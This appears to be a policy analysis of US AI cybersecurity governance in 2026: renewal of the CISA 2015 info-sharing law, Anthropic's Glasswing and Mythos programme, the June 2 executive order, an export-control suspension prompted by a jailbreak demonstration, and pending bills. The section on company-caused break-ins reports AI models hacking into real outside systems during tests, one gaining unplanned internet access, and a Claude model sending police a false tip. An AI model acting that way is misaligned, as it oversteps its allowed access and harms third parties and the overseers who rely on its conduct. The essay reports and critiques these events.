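Congress has already passed a separate law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents. The rule to implement it missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

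Tews has broad support for renewal itself. Schwartz told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel in June that renewing the law was the most important thing Congress could do, and that the law applies to AI vulnerabilities as much as to any others. Prem Trivedi, who said he does not agree with industry on everything, backed him.

The remaining dispute is over how long to renew the law and whether to change it first. Bureaucracy Times reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in November that the law's age makes it difficult to report threats specific to AI. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would like them to mention distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He recommends a medium-term renewal now and an update later.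 That seems wiser than waiting for a perfect bill, and companies wouldn't have to wonder every few months whether the law will expire.

### Who passes on the warnings, and who fixes the flaws?

Companies in the same industry usually exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, rather than directly. Tews told the June panel that the first ISAC grew out of the breakup of AT&T, when the government needed a way to reach many telephone companies instead of one. Other industries followed, including hospitality, where hotels, restaurants and shopping malls found that they faced similar threats. She said that companies join partly for the legal protection.

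The Trump administration's 2025 AI action plan called for an AI-ISAC as well. Schwartz said the proposal had worried people because Homeland Security would run it, while industry had created almost all the successful ISACs and then brought in government as a partner. Homeland Security had also made such partnerships harder in March 2025, when it canceled the advisory body through which infrastructure companies worked with the agency. Schwartz said the department had promised a replacement within the quarter, but more than a year later there was none. Kate Charlet of Google thought an AI-ISAC could be useful for discussing distillation, but pointed out that AI-enabled attacks also hit banks and hospitals, which have their own ISACs.

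The voluntary clearinghouse that the June 2 executive order calls for has a different job. It would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities so that companies don't duplicate each other's work, then check that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Schwartz hoped that infrastructure companies would also use it to tell each other which patches had broken their systems.

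Panelists could not tell how the clearinghouse and the AI-ISAC would fit together. Schwartz said both plans were so general that people were "seeing what they want to see" in them. In August, Swarztrauber told Tews that the White House had set up the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. He said the Treasury Department runs it and that it builds on a coordination center Carnegie Mellon University has had since 1988. He gave no figures for the flaws it had handled or the patches it had distributed, so its results are hard to judge.

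Trivedi expected the clearinghouse to have plenty of information about vulnerabilities but worried that it would be less good at sharing fixes. He wanted members to share what they had learned about repair, including how they used AI to manage patches. He is probably right to focus on repair, since open-source fixes already lag far behind discoveries. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was also sending fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer people, and renewing CISA 2015 would not change that.

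Some organizations won't act even on a good warning. As an example, Tews told the panel about the Chinese hackers in AEI's network. The friend who called to warn her said the same intruders were inside other think tanks on Massachusetts Avenue, apparently because the hackers thought these were all part of the government. CISA 2015 is meant to encourage this kind of warning, but Tews could not interest AEI's president in it.

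## Should industry or government lead on AI cybersecurity?

On May 28, 2026, Tews addressed the question of who should direct the defense against AI-enabled attacks. Renewing CISA 2015 would let companies keep warning each other, but it would leave that question open.

Tews wants industry to lead, mainly because it can move faster than government. She writes that threats change in hours, while regulators work through slow cycles of drafts and public comments. She also argues that the companies that build the models have the technical knowledge to notice when a risk has changed. Under her proposal, companies would act first, and agencies would then turn what works into standards. Federal evaluators would hear about vulnerabilities continuously from programs like Glasswing, without waiting for formal reports. Government would also fill the gaps that industry leaves, keep the market open to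 more than a few companies, and set "minimum floors to prevent the worst outcomes".

Tews doesn't explain what a floor would require or what would happen to a company that fell below it. This matters because a standard that companies can ignore isn't really a floor, and making one binding would probably take an act of Congress.

### The change at Glasswing

Tews's main example is a change in Glasswing's confidentiality rules. At first, Anthropic's agreements with its partners restricted what they could tell outsiders about Mythos's findings. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that Anthropic began loosening these restrictions in mid-May. Partners could then choose to share findings, best practices, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure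 norms.

Tews writes that partners may share "three vulnerability findings, security tools, and critical mitigation insights". The "three" is almost certainly a mistake and was meant to count the kinds of information, since Babu mentions no limit on findings. Tews also says that partners must share the fix along with the flaw, but Babu reports no such condition beyond the usual disclosure norms.

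Anthropic published little about the change and did not mention it in the long May 22 update on Glasswing or on the program's main page. The best account comes from a spokesperson, who told Reuters that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset because they worried that attackers would target them.

Tews claims that this "unfolded entirely within the industry". But Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had written to Anthropic's chief executive asking for the same change. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) presents the new rules as a response to the letter. The timing supports Tews's account, since American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Gottheimer released the letter on May 18, days after Anthropic had begun telling partners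 about the change. Anthropic may have received the letter earlier, so it's hard to say how much difference it made.

*Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to Mythos. Anthropic expanded the program in June, after what it described as weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. If the White House delayed the expansion, that supports Tews's complaint that government slows defenders down, but it also means that Anthropic was not running the program alone.

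Even if Tews's account is right, her example supports her argument less than she wants. Anthropic lifted a restriction it had agreed to only weeks before, which shows that a company can correct its own mistake quickly, but not that companies will do so when they would lose customers, or that they will agree with each other about what is safe.

The leading companies had already disagreed about how widely to release their models. Uren points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all its customers and relied on built-in safeguards, while Anthropic kept Mythos to a small group. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 might be the better of the two at cybersecurity tasks. One company's caution achieves much less if a competitor sells something similar, and "industry must lead" doesn't settle which approach to follow when the leading companies disagree. A common minimum would help, so Tews's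 floors may matter more to her argument than the one line she gives them suggests.

### Government testing before release

Tews's favorite government program is CAISI's testing of new models. In May the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release and keep studying them afterward. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Evaluators can then see what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

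Tews calls this "directionally correct" because it looks for problems before release, and she thinks the involvement of several leading developers makes it more credible. She wants CAISI to build its safety benchmarks on what companies have learned from programs like Glasswing, and objects to standards that come before practical experience. That advice would be sensible for an agency new to the work, but CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, including some of unreleased models. Developers know their own models best, but CAISI can compare unreleased models from several competitors, so in testing, at least, government has experience that industry lacks.

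### The June 2 executive order

Tews's article begins with the news that President Trump had halted a planned executive order on AI, which she sees as a sign that the government was taking oversight seriously. But Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the White House postponed the May 21 signing over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive, which suggests the opposite. Trump signed a revised version on June 2, five days after Tews's article came out.

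The order invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. The May draft allowed up to 90 days for this, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allows 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who also get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The public would presumably wait longer than 30 days.

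A classified set of tests determines which models the order covers. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the bodies developing the tests include NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the NSA administers the tests.

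CISA also has to help protect the government's own networks, partly through directives like the one with a three-day deadline that Tews described in June. Uren reported in May that the agency was considering that deadline for fixing flaws already under attack, down from the default of three weeks.

Kevin Frazier raised several doubts about the order when he spoke with Tews. CISA had lost staff, and he said its new director was not rehiring nearly fast enough. The order doesn't specify whether the 30 days are calendar or business days. Frazier also asked why the NSA, working in secret, should define a covered model when CAISI presumably has more expertise in AI.

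CSIS is more hopeful about staffing because the order includes plans to hire more cybersecurity experts. But it also notes that the national security community has sometimes kept zero-days for its own intelligence work, which makes the NSA's role more awkward. CSIS recommends that the community keep none of the zero-days found during these reviews. It thinks Chinese developers are close enough behind that any flaw left open for American spies would soon be open to China as well.

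Frazier was also unsure how voluntary the process would be, because an administration could publicly praise companies that took part and criticize those that didn't, with consequences for their business. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order's text expressly disclaims any power to require a license or permit for an AI model. In her introduction to the episode, Tews also asks whether the framework could become coercive, but she doesn't answer the question.

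### The export controls

The government soon showed that it could take a model off the market without using the order. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a publicly available model related to Mythos, with extra safeguards. On June 12, a few hours after Tews's panel on Capitol Hill, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, the company had to switch off both models for every customer.

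Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a stake in the dispute because its product had just been shut down, but others also objected. Stockopedia's *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* reports that cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the ban, saying it hampered defenders. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, describes a letter in which House members of both parties asked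 the administration whether other AI companies should expect the same treatment.

The government reversed the decision after 18 days, as Evan Swarztrauber told Tews in August. He called Washington's overall response "a bit of whiplash".

The episode is a good example for Tews of government leading badly, but it fits her explanation less well. She says government is too slow, and here it acted three days after the release. The government seems to have lacked technical evidence and a fair procedure. Anthropic drew a different lesson from Tews's. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

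### When the companies caused the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI companies became a source of attacks. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt at concealment in those cases.

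Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

Tews could reasonably cite these responses in support of her view. The companies published embarrassing accounts of their own failures and made specific changes within months, while Congress was still discussing bills.

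But they were responding to harm they had caused to others. OpenAI's first fixes may not have been enough. In late September, weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Some disclosures also came late. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

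The incidents also expose a gap in the oversight that Tews supports. CAISI's agreements and the executive order mainly address what a model could do once customers have it. OpenAI's models did their damage during the company's own testing, when a government review before release might not have started. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test and no way to protect itself from a mistake in the setup. This is a strong argument for some outside check on how companies test dangerous models, which her article does not propose.

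### Safeguards that stopped the defenders

Swarztrauber told Tews that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack with an American frontier model, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

The refusal is understandable, because someone investigating a break-in has to ask about the same code and methods as someone planning one, and a model often can't distinguish between them. AI companies try to solve this by vetting people. OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for defenders who verify their identity, and in October Anthropic expanded a similar program, as Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports. Vetting helps companies that sign up in advance, but a company that hasn't may not have time to apply once it is under attack.

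Open-weight models create a bigger problem for controlled access. Anyone can download one and run it privately, so the developer can't withdraw it or see what people do with it. CSIS notes that users can also easily remove safeguards. In spring 2026 Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. Uren concludes that a skilled person with an older model isn't as far behind a beginner with Mythos as it seems, and that holding back the newest models for 90 days would achieve less than officials hoped.

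Uren advised waiting and gathering evidence before regulating, for example on how many zero-days each new model finds and whether software makers patch them. But waiting was risky, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

Glasswing and the executive order both depend on giving defenders a head start, which lasts only until open-weight models catch up. A few months are still useful if defenders spend them patching. But each time an open model catches up, who gets early access matters less, and the main question becomes who will pay for repairs, whereas Tews's May article is almost entirely about how companies share what they find.

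### Who chooses the first defenders?

Somebody has to decide who gets the head start while it lasts, and Liz Chernow of Comcast told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that no single company should make that decision. The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors that depend on one another in complicated ways, and she argued that an AI developer can't fully understand those connections, however good its intentions. In a paper for Aspen Digital, she and her colleagues proposed a public and accountable process in which the sectors' coordinating councils would help choose.

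Comcast's complaint is fair, though Comcast isn't neutral, since it would be a strong candidate for early access under such a process. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, and smaller banks could do little but hope it would share what it learned. Anthropic seems to see the problem too, since it suggested when it launched Glasswing that an independent body bringing together public and private organizations might eventually be the best home for such work.

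Tews could accept Chernow's proposal without giving up much. Companies would still build the models and find the flaws, and government would fill a gap that industry cannot fill by itself. The main risk is delay, since a council that took three months to agree on a list would use up much of the head start.

### What Congress could require

CSIS goes further than Comcast and wants Congress to require companies to look for and patch vulnerabilities, or at least to give them strong incentives to do so. It also asks for public money for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which often can't afford the work. Google's charitable arm funded the CSIS report, but the case for helping these organizations doesn't depend on whose security tools they use.

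One of CSIS's ideas is very close to what Tews describes. The White House would ask Glasswing companies to help write basic security requirements for software, and six months later the government would stop buying products that didn't meet them. The requirements would draw on industry's knowledge and be binding at least for the government's own suppliers.

CSIS also supports the 30-day review but would make it mandatory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Frazier doubts that computing power is still a good measure of risk now that open models are so capable, and Provos's results suggest that he is right.

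By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Tews's article predates the current versions, so her likely view of them has to be inferred from her general principles.

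Government evaluations of AI models fit Tews's position, since she already supports CAISI's. A government power to block dangerous models also fits if it is rarely used, because it is hard to see how else a floor could "prevent the worst outcomes". Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is probably the closest to her position, because it sets no binding federal safety standards and so would leave room for standards to follow practice.

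Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put government in the lead by making companies wait for an agency's approval before releasing an advanced model. Tews would very likely oppose the Act.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is harder to classify. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which goes well beyond setting minimum standards. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Tews would probably dislike that, but the evaluators would give the government the continuous information she says it needs, and they could observe the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

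The same draft would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Liability fits Tews's preference for regulating outcomes because it would let OpenAI decide how to run its tests but make it pay if its models broke into another company's systems. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and that kind of delay made her want industry to lead.
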